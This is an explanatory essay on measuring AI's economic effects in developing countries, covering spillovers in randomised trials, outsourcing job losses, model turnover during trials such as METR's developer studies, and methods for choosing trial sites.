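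A region's average gain depends as much on the share of people who use AI as on how much each user gains. If 16% of people use an AI adviser that raises their incomes by 10%, average income rises by about 1.6%. This assumes that users start with average incomes and that nobody else gains or loses, but other people often do.

### Customers taken from a neighbour

In an invented example, each market has 16 traders who earn $100 a month. One trader in each market gets an AI adviser, learns to attract customers and earns $20 more. Only $5 of this comes from new spending. The other $15 comes from the 15 neighbouring traders, who lose $1 each.

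| Traders with the adviser | Profit with the adviser | Profit without it | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 | $100 |
| 4 of 16 | $117 | $96 | $101.25 |
| 12 of 16 | $109 | $88 | $103.75 |
| All 16 | $105 | – | $105 |

A researcher who assigns the adviser by lottery within a single market will find that traders with it earn $21 more than those without it, whether 4 traders have it or 12. But if a ministry gives the adviser to everyone, each trader gains only $5. The lottery estimate is about four times the actual gain because the adviser makes the traders without it poorer.

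Researchers can detect losses among non-users by randomizing twice. They first randomly choose what share of traders in each market will get the adviser, with some markets getting none, and then randomly choose which traders get it. Traders in the markets with no adviser earn $100, while traders without it in a market where 12 others have it earn $88, a loss of $12. Researchers can also compare average profit across whole markets to see how much of the users' gain is new money.

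It is worth including markets where everyone is given AI, because spillovers may not grow in proportion to the number of users. The first few users may take customers from their neighbours, while later users may only win back customers they had lost.

The design is expensive. A trial with 960 traders in 60 markets has only 60 separate units for measuring spillovers, just as the Ghanaian trial of a maths tutor had only 11 schools. The markets also have to be far enough apart that shoppers don't move between them. Otherwise markets without the adviser lose customers to markets that have it, which again distorts the comparison.

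Two of the phone trials came close to this design. In Uganda, researchers compared whole markets with and without the phone marketplace, and in Guinea-Bissau they compared cashew prices by how many nearby growers had received messages. The benefit there seemed to spread to other growers, so comparing growers who received messages with those who didn't understates the effect, while the same kind of comparison overstates the effect in the invented markets.

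A researcher can't tell in advance whether a trial that measures only AI users will overstate or understate the benefit to a region. Boats without phones in Kerala gained because boats with phones took surplus fish elsewhere. An AI adviser that teaches farmers to grow more could help their neighbours, who copy the method, but could also hurt them if the extra harvest lowers the price.

A region's total gains and losses also include those of shoppers. If traders compete by cutting prices, some of what they lose goes to their customers. In the Kenyan trial of AI business advice, weaker owners with the adviser were more likely to mention discounts or advertising. Some of their lost profit may therefore have gone to shoppers, many of whom could be poorer than the college-educated owners. The trial followed owners' sales and profits, so nobody knows whether shoppers gained.

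### Jobs that depend on foreign clients

Even a trial that randomises whole markets misses a change that reaches all of them at once. Suppose a town has a call centre that works for American companies, and it closes because those companies start using AI. Its staff spend less, and shopkeepers' monthly profits fall from $100 to $80. Half of the shopkeepers have an AI adviser that adds $10, so they earn $90. A trial would correctly measure a gain of $10, although every shopkeeper is worse off than before. The loss came from the American companies' use of AI, and it would have happened even if nobody in the town used AI.

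A trial inside a call centre would not show whether AI adds or removes jobs across a region, because that also depends on companies outside the trial. In one study, customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, resolved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. If their client has a fixed number of problems to solve, it now needs about 13% fewer agents. But if cheaper support persuades companies to send more work to the Philippines, call centres there may need more agents.

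The strongest sign of losses so far comes from online freelancing. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to developing countries on one major platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. The figure covers only that platform, though, and clients who left may have hired elsewhere.

A broader study in South Asia, which compared job adverts from 196,202 firms before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, found a much smaller effect. Going from the lower quarter to the upper quarter of firms by AI exposure was associated with a 1.6% fall in adverts. Monthly adverts fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. In India, entry-level jobs were the worst affected.

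Job adverts fell more at South Asian firms with foreign owners or customers than at purely local ones, as we would expect if foreign companies were bringing work home or automating it. But the World Bank acknowledges that firms with foreign links may also have adopted AI faster themselves, so the comparison can't show whether adverts fell because of lower foreign demand or changes inside the firms.

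Other evidence is less alarming. Across 84 economies between 2021 and 2025, ChatGPT's release strongly reduced adverts for the most replaceable jobs in high-income countries, but the effect elsewhere was smaller and indistinguishable from zero. However, online adverts are a poor record of hiring in countries where most people find work informally. Some studies have found that AI leads rich countries to send more work abroad because it makes foreign workers more productive, while others have found no effect.

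There is fairly strong evidence that AI has reduced hiring for some exposed jobs in South Asia, but so far only suggestive evidence that rich countries' use of AI is already shrinking service exports as a whole.

Few people in poor countries do this kind of work, but it can be important for economic growth and for young people's job prospects. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up service exports, and some countries in their region have youth unemployment above 25%. If a call centre closes there, an educated young worker may lose one of the few good jobs available.

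### Will poor countries catch up or fall behind?

The World Bank is optimistic about AI in poor countries because they have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and training more takes decades. AI can help a less experienced person do part of an expert's job, or let a nurse take over a task such as reading a medical scan. Much of this can work on basic phones. According to the World Bank, AI weather forecasts helped some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana save as much as $560 each.

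Yet the same report projects that the gap between countries will widen. In its most likely scenario, the difference between high-income countries and the rest in the share of people using AI grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in rich economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would take longer to catch up.

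Sceptics agree about the scarcity but doubt that AI alone can relieve it. AI tools need support factors such as electricity, drugs, credit and records, which economists call complements. Mousa points out that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Tools also work less well on people missing from their training data. Developers of a skin-disease app reported an accuracy of roughly 70%, but when researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, the right diagnosis was among its top five only 17% of the time.

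Mousa argues that even if AI could make a region rich, investors may not supply what it needs, such as power lines, because several things are usually missing at once and an investor who supplies only one earns little. Electricity has been useful for 140 years without reaching everyone. This is a strong argument against expecting the missing things to appear quickly, though it doesn't rule out cheap tools designed to work without them.

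The economist Daniel Björkegren adds in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* that poor countries have fewer people for AI to assist. Managers, technicians and professionals make up less than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 41% in high-income ones. Firms in rich countries are adding AI to jobs that already exist, but a firm that has never had a marketing department has no marketing jobs to add it to.

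Björkegren and Mousa disagree about who would gain from full automation. It worries workers in rich countries, but Björkegren thinks it might help less educated workers elsewhere. A small manufacturer who can't use AI to improve a spreadsheet might still ask it for a complete advertising campaign. Mousa replies to such arguments that if AI needs no people to guide it, it needs no local people either, and the money goes to whoever owns the system.

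Which of them is right depends largely on the price of AI. If many companies offer similar AI, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it, and the manufacturer keeps most of the benefit. If a few companies can charge what the campaign is worth, they keep the benefit instead. Firms can already download and adapt several capable models for free, which supports Björkegren's view. But a handful of companies own the best models, and the manufacturer still needs customers who can afford the product.

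### A trade model with an unexpected answer

In the standard Heckscher–Ohlin model of trade, each country exports goods made with the resources it has plenty of. Rich countries have many skilled workers, poor countries have many unskilled workers, and trade brings the wages of each type of worker closer together across countries. A 2026 essay applied the model to AI that replaces skilled workers and found that wages in rich and poor countries would move closer together.

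Suppose skilled workers earn $30 a day and unskilled workers $10 in both the North and the South. In the North, 80% of workers are skilled, so the average wage is $26. In the South, 20% are skilled, so the average is $14. AI then does skilled work so cheaply that skilled pay falls to $15. Unskilled pay rises to $15, because unskilled workers now have plenty of cheap skilled help. The average wage becomes $15 in both regions, which is $11 lower in the North and $1 higher in the South.

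But AI also earns profits for its owners. Suppose there are four Southerners for every Northerner, and AI earns $50 a day for each group of five. If the North owns 80% of it, each Northerner receives an average of $40 on top of a $15 wage, for a total of $55. Each Southerner earns the same wage but receives only $2.50 from AI, for a total of $17.50. The North was 1.9 times as rich as the South and is now 3.1 times as rich, even though wages are equal. To keep the ratio at 1.9, the South would have to own about half of the AI in this example. In the essay's own version, that share was around two-thirds.

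The South as a whole gains in absolute terms here, from $14 to $17.50, but its skilled workers' wages halve while its unskilled workers' wages rise by half. In the model, skilled workers like the call-centre staff lose whether or not their own country adopts AI.

The model helps explain the mechanism, but its estimate of the size of the effect is unreliable. It attributes the whole income gap between countries to skills, which by common estimates account for only about half of it. A nurse, for example, earns far more in London than in Lagos. The result also reverses if AI makes skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, because their pay would then rise and rich countries have more of them. Trials at single firms have found cases of AI helping workers, and the evidence from job adverts includes cases of it replacing them.

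### Can trials help with such questions?

Oliver Hanney, who works at the development economics website VoxDev, argues in *There is no randomising a technological revolution* that his field has spent decades perfecting trials and is now badly prepared for the questions that matter most. For example, a finance minister may want to know whether to borrow for data centres, or which industries will employ people once AI and robots do basic work. Trials can't answer these questions because researchers can't randomly give AI to one world economy and withhold it from another. Hanney wants more scenarios, models of whole economies and simple tracking of who uses AI. He also wants economists to publish judgements they hold with 70–80% confidence, because otherwise people who know less about poor countries will do the forecasting.

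Hanney is right that trials can't answer these questions directly, and he doesn't want to stop running them. But the models he asks for need numbers, and trials are one of the best sources. A common method for forecasting AI's effect on a whole economy, which the economist Daron Acemoglu pioneered, uses roughly this formula:

gain in the economy's productivity ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × gain in productivity on those tasks.

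If AI makes people 15% more productive at tasks that account for 5% of GDP, the economy becomes about 0.75% more productive. Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.66% over ten years for the United States. The productivity gain on the tasks has to come from studies of people doing them, so a forecaster who ignores trials has to guess it.

A forecast of this kind depends on local evidence at least as much as a trial does, because it takes a result from, say, one company's call centres and applies it to office work in many countries. When the World Bank extends the method to 52 countries, it attributes the larger gains in rich ones to the kinds of jobs people do and how many people use AI. If AI also helps less with the same task in places where records are on paper or the power fails, the method will overstate the gains in poor countries.

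A forecaster who applied the $21 gain from the invented market to every trader in a country would predict about four times the true gain of $5. To estimate the true gain, the forecaster would need a trial that varied the share of traders using AI.

Trials of AI users don't measure how much service work companies in rich countries send abroad after they adopt AI. Researchers could estimate this by giving an AI tool to a random half of a group of such companies and recording their contracts with foreign suppliers. They would still need a model to estimate how the change in contracts affects wages in Manila, but they would no longer have to assume whether higher productivity per agent leads to fewer agents or more work.

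## Does a finding about one AI model hold for the next?

The numbers that forecasters take from a trial come from people using one AI model, which its maker may have replaced before the results appear. An official who reads the Kenyan trial of business advice today learns what GPT-4 did for business owners in 2023. Part of that finding may still be true, but newer models have probably made the rest out of date.

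### What changes while researchers are measuring

Rainfall and prices change from year to year, which makes a farming trial hard to apply to later seasons, but the fertiliser stays the same. David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist at the University of Zurich, makes this point in VoxDev's *How should development economists think about the future of AI?* (2025), where he contrasts fertiliser and bed nets, which barely change over decades, with AI, which changes monthly. Phones in Kerala were closer to fertiliser, because a call to a buyer did the same job for a fisherman in 2001 as in 1997.

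The price and speed of an AI tool can change within three months. On 1 September 2026, Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, found Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic, faster and easier to use than the original Fable. Eleven weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reviewed its successor, Fable 5.2, which was considerably cheaper and up to 30% faster.

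Users change too. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at technology companies, point out in *From More to Better* that some people get better at asking for what they want, while others give up after a bad start and may not return even when the model improves. People also find new uses. A two-week experiment with a coding assistant might cover only routine bug fixes, while customers later use it to move whole systems to new software. Reweighting the results can't estimate the effect on a task that nobody did during the experiment.

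The comparison group changes as well. Mobile phone towers went up in Kerala district by district, and boats without a signal couldn't use phones, so Jensen could compare boats with and without them. A new AI model reaches everyone with a suitable phone and a data connection at once, including people whom a lottery left without the tool.

Suppose a farm-advice tool raises monthly income by $10 compared with having no AI, and a free chatbot raises it by $8. If nobody in the comparison group uses the chatbot, a trial will measure a gain of $10. If half of them do, it will measure $6, although the tool is as good as before. The $6 is an average of $10 for farmers who would otherwise have no AI and $2 for farmers who would otherwise use the chatbot. A ministry needs both the $10 and the $2, because the share of chatbot users will differ in its country and will probably rise. Researchers can ask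 the comparison group about chatbots, but they can't see which farmers given the tool would otherwise have used one. It helps to record everyone's AI use before the lottery, as the researchers did in Kenya.

### Trial length and model releases

*AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies poverty, examined 741 AI trials in the main economics registry. On average, researchers planned for 11.3 months between the first start date and the last end date, which the note equates to more than three generations of models.

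The Center for Global Development estimated the length of a generation as the average interval between announcements of leading companies' flagship models. More than three generations in 11.3 months means a new one at least every four months or so. The figure is rough because it depends on which companies and releases count. If the count includes several companies, a tool that runs on one company's models would go through fewer generations. Users also may not notice an improvement with each new model. Mowshowitz thought Fable 5.2 was no better for most purposes than another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, but much better for long or difficult tasks. Three generations might therefore make little difference to a trader who wants a slogan but a large difference to one who wants a business plan.

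The 11.3 months also leave out much of the work. A trial can take two years or longer from planning to final survey, which would be at least six generations at the same pace. One answer is to run shorter trials, such as the eight-week trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone, which the Center for Global Development praises for its speed. But eight weeks is too short to show whether pupils keep what they learned, or whether business owners learn to ignore bad advice.

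### A trial repeated with later tools

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run nearly the same trial twice. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can use and improve, listed 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI. In August 2025 it began the second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports both sets of results.

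| Developers | Period | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first study | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Better tools, different developers or different projects could each explain the difference between the 19% slowdown and the later 18% speed-up. The slowdown was measured across all 16 developers, but the speed-up covers only the ten who came back, and its interval includes no change. Comparing the first study with the new recruits gives a smaller improvement, but the recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

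More developers also refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

If a developer has ten equally long tasks and AI halves the time for four of them, the true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of 12.5%. METR therefore thinks that the real speed-up was larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Some of these estimates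 deliberately use assumptions that favour high speed-ups.

Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubts the gain is that large. Developers in the first study had greatly overestimated their own speed-up.

METR's developers are professionals in a rich-country industry. The first study paid them about as much per hour as the average owner in the Kenyan trial earned in a month. We can therefore learn little about traders or farmers from the size of the developers' speed-up, but repeated trials with traders or farmers are hard to interpret too. The Ugandan trial of business advice is the closest thing to a repeat of the Kenyan one, but the two differ in their firms, training and length as well as their tools. If weak businesses in Uganda don't lose money,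 any of these differences could be the reason.

### Which findings might last?

A company can replace a model overnight, which may immediately reduce a tool's errors or improve its Kiswahili, but a farmer with no cash for fertiliser still cannot follow advice to use it. Findings about who can reach a tool, who trusts it and who can act on its advice should therefore last longer than findings about error rates or language quality, though this is a hypothesis and the evidence for it is mixed.

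The best evidence that a finding about one AI model can hold for the next comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). The study randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do short professional tasks with one of 13 AI models or without AI. Experts graded the work out of 7. On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.5. When the models did these tasks alone, the weaker ones scored about 3.3–3.7 and the best scored above 6. But people who used AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse.

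If that pattern is general, an estimate of how well people work with AI would stay accurate for years, even as the models improved. An experiment that Yanagizawa-Drott describes to VoxDev, with a charity in Ghana hiring graduates to teach in rural schools, fits the pattern. When AI alone screened the applications, the likelihood of a successful hire rose by about 70%, but human reviewers who saw the AI's recommendations did not do significantly better than reviewers without them.

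An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In Merali (2024), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 300 professional translators worked with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and speed by 12.3%. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, so a better model changed who gained and by how much. The consultants may have added little to the best drafts because their tasks took only about 26 minutes and any grade of 5 or more earned the full bonus.

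Access, trust and the ability to act also seem to change at different speeds. Access has changed slowly so far, with the ratio of AI use between the Global North and South holding steady. Over longer periods it can change completely, as it did when handsets became cheap in Kerala. Trust can change within months, as it did among METR's developers. Differences in the ability to act seem to last longest. In Kerala, the owners of large boats still gained the most from knowing prices after every boat had a phone. That evidence comes from phones, though, and nobody knows whether AI will follow the same course.

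Whether the Kenyan trial's finding would hold for a newer model depends on why the weaker businesses lost money. In the earlier example, an owner who chose a good suggestion only 20% of the time lost $4 a month on average. If a newer model made fewer bad suggestions, so that the same owner chose a good one 60% of the time, the owner would gain $8 a month on average. If the owners in the trial lost money because they had no capital or customers, a better model would change much less.

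### Several models in one trial

Randomly assigning similar people to an older or a newer model at the same time avoids the confusion in METR's repeated study. METR has since tried this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave participants eight hours to make a computer program run faster using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because this was a pilot with one task, it is better evidence that the method works than of how much the newer model would speed up other work. *Cyborg evals* proposes the same kind of comparison for each new generation of models, on the grounds that people used to AI can no longer provide a normal "without AI" result.

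A comparison between two models doesn't show whether either is better than nothing, which is what a ministry buying its first tool wants to know. Researchers can more easily include a group without AI in poor regions, where most people still don't use it. The Center for Global Development suggests a third group with a cheaper model, or one that runs on most phones, which a government could afford to expand. Testing the more expensive model is also useful, because models of that quality may be affordable a few years later.

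Testing each extra model also takes more participants. If Merali's 500 professionals were split evenly, each of the 14 groups would have about 36 people. A comparison between two such groups can reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of an SD or more, which is larger than the gain in any of the school trials.

Another proposal, from *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, is to keep a fixed set of about 50 tasks and pay people to repeat them with every new model, at a cost of roughly $10,000 each time. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and list shared task libraries among the solutions already emerging. Repeating tasks works when they take an hour and have a checkable answer, but a farmer's harvest can't be repeated with each new model.

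### Updates under a written rule

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning the model, or keeping all participants on the same version throughout. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the developer may withdraw that version before the results are out, and few ministries would want a tool that its supplier never updates.

Researchers can instead allow updates under a rule they write before the trial. SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for planning medical trials of AI, already asks researchers to state how they will handle updates. For a farm-advice service, the rule might be to adopt the supplier's newest standard model every three months if it answers 200 test questions in the local language at least as well as the old one. The trial would then measure the effect of a maintained service, which is what a ministry would buy.

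The objection is that the result combines the effects of several models. If the service raises incomes by 2% in the first half of the year and 8% in the second, the cause could be the newer model, the farmers' practice with the tool or a better harvest. Researchers could isolate the newer model's effect by moving a random half of the farmers to it three months early. A cheaper check, which Chou and colleagues describe, is to send users' real questions to both models but show users only the old model's answers. But this compares only the models' answers, and the consultants in Merali's study did no better work with models whose own answers were much better.

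The Center for Global Development says that the skill of the team adapting the tool may matter more than the tool itself. Updates to the tool make the result depend more on that team, so a trial conducted by excellent engineers may be a poor guide to what a ministry's contractor would achieve.

### Measuring how the effect changes with model quality

If a trial includes enough models, researchers can estimate a trend and forecast the effect of models that don't exist yet. Merali found that people finished tasks about 8% faster for each year later their model was released. If that trend continued, a task that takes 20 minutes today would take about 13 in five years.

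The trend uses data from everyone in the trial, so it is more precise than a comparison between any two models, but it is still uncertain. The link with release date could be due to chance, though that is unlikely. The link with computing power is weaker, since a pattern at least that strong would appear about three times in ten if computing power made no difference. The trend also depends on the task. Analytical tasks took about 11% less time for each year of progress, while tasks that required other software showed no clear improvement, perhaps because participants had only a basic chatbot. In METR's pilot, the newer model cut the time by about 45%, although both models were from the same company and the task was much harder than Merali's.

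A model's release date and computing power may also be unreliable measures of its quality in a poor region, since a model can improve in English without improving as much in Kiswahili. Researchers there would need to score each model on local questions first, then relate its effect to those scores.

A trend doesn't help predict what happens when AI starts to do something new. The Center for Global Development gives the example of a trial planned before voice models. No matter how many typed chatbots the trial compared, it could not have predicted results for farmers who can't read but can now ask questions aloud.

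## How should evidence on AI in poor regions be gathered?

Testing several models in one trial does little to help an official whose region is unlike any place where researchers work. So far, researchers have tended to choose richer countries for their AI trials and to run them without government partners.

### Where AI trials take place now

Economists usually register trials publicly before starting them, so the registries show what they plan to study. A Center for Global Development search of the two main economics registries found that trials involving AI were on track to make up one in five new registrations in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. AI's share of trials is lower in low- and middle-income countries than in high-income ones, although it is growing just as fast. High-income countries also host somewhat more trials of all kinds, despite having only 17%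 of the world's people.

These counts are approximate because the search picked up any trial whose description mentioned AI, including older kinds such as facial recognition, and only about two-thirds of the AI entries showed a country. More than half of the AI trials concern behaviour, education or labour, so less than half cover farming, health and all other subjects combined.

Governments take part, as partners or through public schools, clinics and services, in 14.1% of all registered trials but only 10.7% of AI trials. Counting every unclear case as governmental would raise these figures to 15.9% and 11.6%, leaving a similar gap. A ministry that reads the AI trials will therefore mostly learn what happened when someone else delivered the tool. Those results may not predict what happens when the ministry delivers it, as was the case with Kenya's contract teachers.

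### Five regions and money for two trials

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether an AI adviser would help traders in five regions, but can afford trials in only two. The regions differ mainly in the share of traders who finished primary school: 20% in Lakeside, 30% in the Hills, 40% on the Plains, 80% in the Port and 90% in the Capital. Suppose also that the adviser's effect on monthly profit can differ between two regions by up to $1 for every 10-point difference in that share. A result from the Hills could be off by up to $1 for the Plains and up to $5 for the Port.

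For each untested region, the ministry plans to use the result from the most similar tested region. The table shows the sum of the largest possible errors in the three untested regions.

| How the ministry chooses | Sites | Largest possible errors, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience (near the universities and survey firms) | Port and Capital | $15 |
| Lottery | Any of ten pairs | $3 to $15, average $6.90 |
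| Smallest total error | Hills and Port | $3 |

The Capital would do as well as the Port in the last row, so the ministry can pick whichever is cheaper.

Computer scientists call the last method the k-median problem. Companies face the same problem when they place a fixed number of warehouses as close as possible to their customers. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* that, under certain conditions, this method is the best way to hand-pick trial sites if the goal is to limit the worst-case loss. That loss is the most that people could lose, on average across regions, because a government adopted a harmful tool or rejected a useful one.

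The main condition is that the possible difference in effects between any two regions is more than about 1.25 times a trial's standard error. In the example, the smallest such difference is $1, so each trial would need a standard error below about $0.80. With less precise trials, the ministry might do better to combine the two results, because averaging reduces random error.

The method also depends on choosing the right characteristics. If access to credit determines who gains, and credit is unrelated to schooling, the ministry has measured the wrong distances. Montiel Olea and colleagues acknowledge that no way of weighting the characteristics is obviously best, and that the answer is sensitive to the weights.

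Many experimenters recommend choosing sites by lottery. A lottery stops anyone from steering the trials towards favourable places, and with dozens of sites it would also produce a fair cross-section of the country. With only two sites, both often land in the same kind of region. In the example, three regions have little schooling and two have more, so four of the ten possible pairs leave out one group. A ministry can also prevent steering by publishing its rule for choosing sites before applying it.

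### Choosing the sites that would change decisions

Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, use more information than a list of regional characteristics to choose trial sites. They were planning trials of a short training session that shows migrant workers and their families how to send money by phone. An earlier trial had followed 813 migrants in Dhaka, Bangladesh's capital, whose families lived in the poor district of Gaibandha. The training increased the money sent home and reduced poverty there. For the new trials, the funder would pay for two sites in each of Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, with 2,000 households per site. Each of the 841 candidate sites paired a district where migrants worked with one where their families lived.

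First, the researchers built a model in which a migrant decides how much to work, spend and send home, and sends the money in the cheapest way. Sending cash with a friend or agent costs more over longer distances. A phone transfer costs the same anywhere but is a nuisance to learn, and the training makes it easier. The researchers set the model's values, such as how much migrants care about their families' spending, to match what migrants did in the earlier trial. They then put in the distances, wages, incomes and family sizes at each candidate site to predict the effect of training there. They repeated this with many plausible sets of values, which showed how uncertain each prediction was and which sites' effects tended to rise and fall together.

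Next, to allow for the model being wrong, they gave it half the weight when judging how closely the effects at two sites were related. The other half went to a simpler assumption, that sites with similar distances and similar family incomes have similar effects.

Finally, they simulated the decisions that would follow from trials at each possible pair of sites. They drew a plausible set of true effects for the whole country and generated the results that trials at those two sites might report, including random error. They then updated the prediction for every site and recommended training wherever the predicted benefit exceeded the cost. After many repetitions, they chose the pair whose recommendations did the most good on average.

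The best trial sites usually had typical distances and incomes, and were not the ones where the researchers expected the largest effects. In Bangladesh, trials at the worst pair of sites would have produced only 13% of the benefit of trials at the best pair. In Pakistan and India, the worst pair came within 8% of the best, because at most sites it was already fairly clear whether the training was worth its cost. Among the Pakistani sites where this was less certain, with at least a one-in-four chance of either answer, trials at the best pair would have produced 41% more benefit than trials at the worst.

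Suppose everyone is already confident that the adviser is worth its cost in two of the five invented regions, the Port and the Capital, but unsure about the other three. A trial in the Port would then hardly affect any decision, so the ministry should run both trials in the regions with less schooling. The k-median method would still choose the Port or the Capital, unless the ministry gave those regions less weight.

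Gechter and colleagues also asked how many sites to use. Each site has fixed costs, so on a given budget more sites mean fewer households at each. In Bangladesh the benefit grew quickly with the first site, then more slowly, and began to fall at five or six sites, compared with three in Pakistan.

In Gechter and colleagues' simulations, simpler methods did badly. One method picked sites at random, then recommended the training everywhere or nowhere depending on the average result. With one random site, the trial was worth almost nothing. Another method applied the same rule to the sites with the highest expected effects, and it did more harm than good in Bangladesh when there were fewer than three sites. These comparisons favour the researchers' method because the simulations assume that their model is true. They also combine random choice with a crude way of using the results, though that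 may be realistic. Gechter and colleagues cite a study in which Brazilian municipal officials cared about how many people a trial included but not about where it took place.

Montiel Olea and colleagues applied the k-median method to the same 41 Bangladeshi sites. For a single trial, it chose the route between Dhaka and Pabna, which was in the middle half of the range on 12 of 13 characteristics. Gechter and colleagues' method chose the route between Dhaka and Noakhali, which was outside the middle half on ten. Their best pair of sites ranked 455th of 820 possible pairs by the k-median measure. This shows how much the choice of method matters, but not which method leads to better decisions. Researchers could test that with a treatment already tried in many places, such as Opower's energy letters, by checking how well results at the sites each method picks predict results at the others.

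For AI business advice, the k-median method is probably the better starting point because it needs only regional statistics. The other method needs a model of why people gain or lose, and nobody yet knows why the weaker businesses in Kenya lost. After a first round of trials, researchers may know enough to build such a model. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) also describes a way to choose sites when researchers are most worried about one specific difference, for example that the target population is poorer than the people at any available site.

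### When a convenient site is good enough

Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, model a pilot that leads to a larger trial only if its result is statistically significant. The larger trial's result then determines whether anyone adopts the treatment. In their model, a pilot with a large budget should recruit a sample that resembles the target population, but one with a tiny budget should recruit only one kind of person.

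Luck affects the result of a tiny pilot more than the choice of participants does. The pilot is mainly meant to give a useful treatment some chance of showing a clear effect, and including groups that cost more to recruit or are likely to respond less makes that harder. Li and colleagues show that the best single group depends on how large an effect researchers expect in it, how well that effect predicts the effect on everyone else, and how cheap the group is to recruit. Testing an AI adviser on 60 traders in a market near the university may be sensible if a larger trial in other regions follows. Without that trial, a ministry has no more reason than before to apply the pilot's result elsewhere.

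### What coordinated trials have achieved

Coordinated trials test the same treatment in several places with a common plan and common measures, so their results are easier to compare than those of the phone studies.

The best-known example is a programme for very poor households that began in rural Bangladesh. It gives each family a productive asset such as livestock, followed by food or cash, training and regular visits for a limited time. In a study published in 2015, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested it with more than 10,000 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Households were still consuming more a year after the programme ended. It cost from roughly $1,500 per household in India to $6,000 in Pakistan, after adjusting for local prices. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs everywhere except Honduras, where many of the chickens given to families died.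 According to Gechter and colleagues, the programme later reached more than 2.1 million households in Bangladesh and over 1.1 million in 14 other countries.

Two later sets of trials found that popular policies had little effect. In the Metaketa trials, published in 2019, separate teams in six countries gave voters information about their politicians' performance before an election. The teams, which had registered a joint analysis before seeing any data, found no evidence that the information changed how people voted overall. In 2021, Blair and colleagues reported trials of community policing in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. Officers held meetings with residents and patrolled on foot, but this did not increase trust in the police or reduce crime.

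If a single trial finds no effect, the place may have been unusual or the trial too small. Several trials that agree are much harder to dismiss, and a joint plan stops teams from publishing only the surprising results. The policing trials also showed that public bodies may deliver a programme unevenly, as the police did with the reforms. The results are therefore good evidence of what police forces do with such a policy, but weak evidence of what the policy could do if they followed it fully.

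Six countries are still too few to explain why results differ between them, as Meager found with seven microcredit trials. Coordination helps most in comparing groups of people within each country. If the gap between strong and weak businesses were the same everywhere, pooling four trials as large and precise as the Kenyan trial of AI advice would halve the width of the interval for that gap. If the gap varied, partial pooling would give a rough idea of how much.

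### What every trial should record

Common measures are useful only if they mean the same thing everywhere, which the Kenyan trial's "low performers" does not. Teams working together could agree before randomization on a few moderators with fixed definitions. For AI business advice, these might include profit adjusted for local prices, a short reading test, access to credit, earlier use of chatbots and a test of how well owners can tell good advice from bad.

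The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets a minimum standard for trials of AI tools. Trials should be large enough to show effects on subgroups of interest, such as those defined by gender or geography. Comparing subgroups by gender and geography alone would not have revealed the division between strong and weak businesses in Kenya.

An average can hide losses, so trials should report effects for each agreed group and across the whole range of incomes, as Meager did for microcredit. Researchers also need a way to detect harm before the final survey. Teams following the playbook choose at least one early warning sign. For traders, this could be a rise in the number who sell goods for less than they paid.

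Researchers should follow up with people who were offered the tool but did not use it, and ask why. The playbook suggests assigning whole schools or villages to the tool, so that people in the comparison group are less likely to pick it up from their neighbours. To measure competitors' losses, researchers would also have to vary the share of traders with the tool from market to market.

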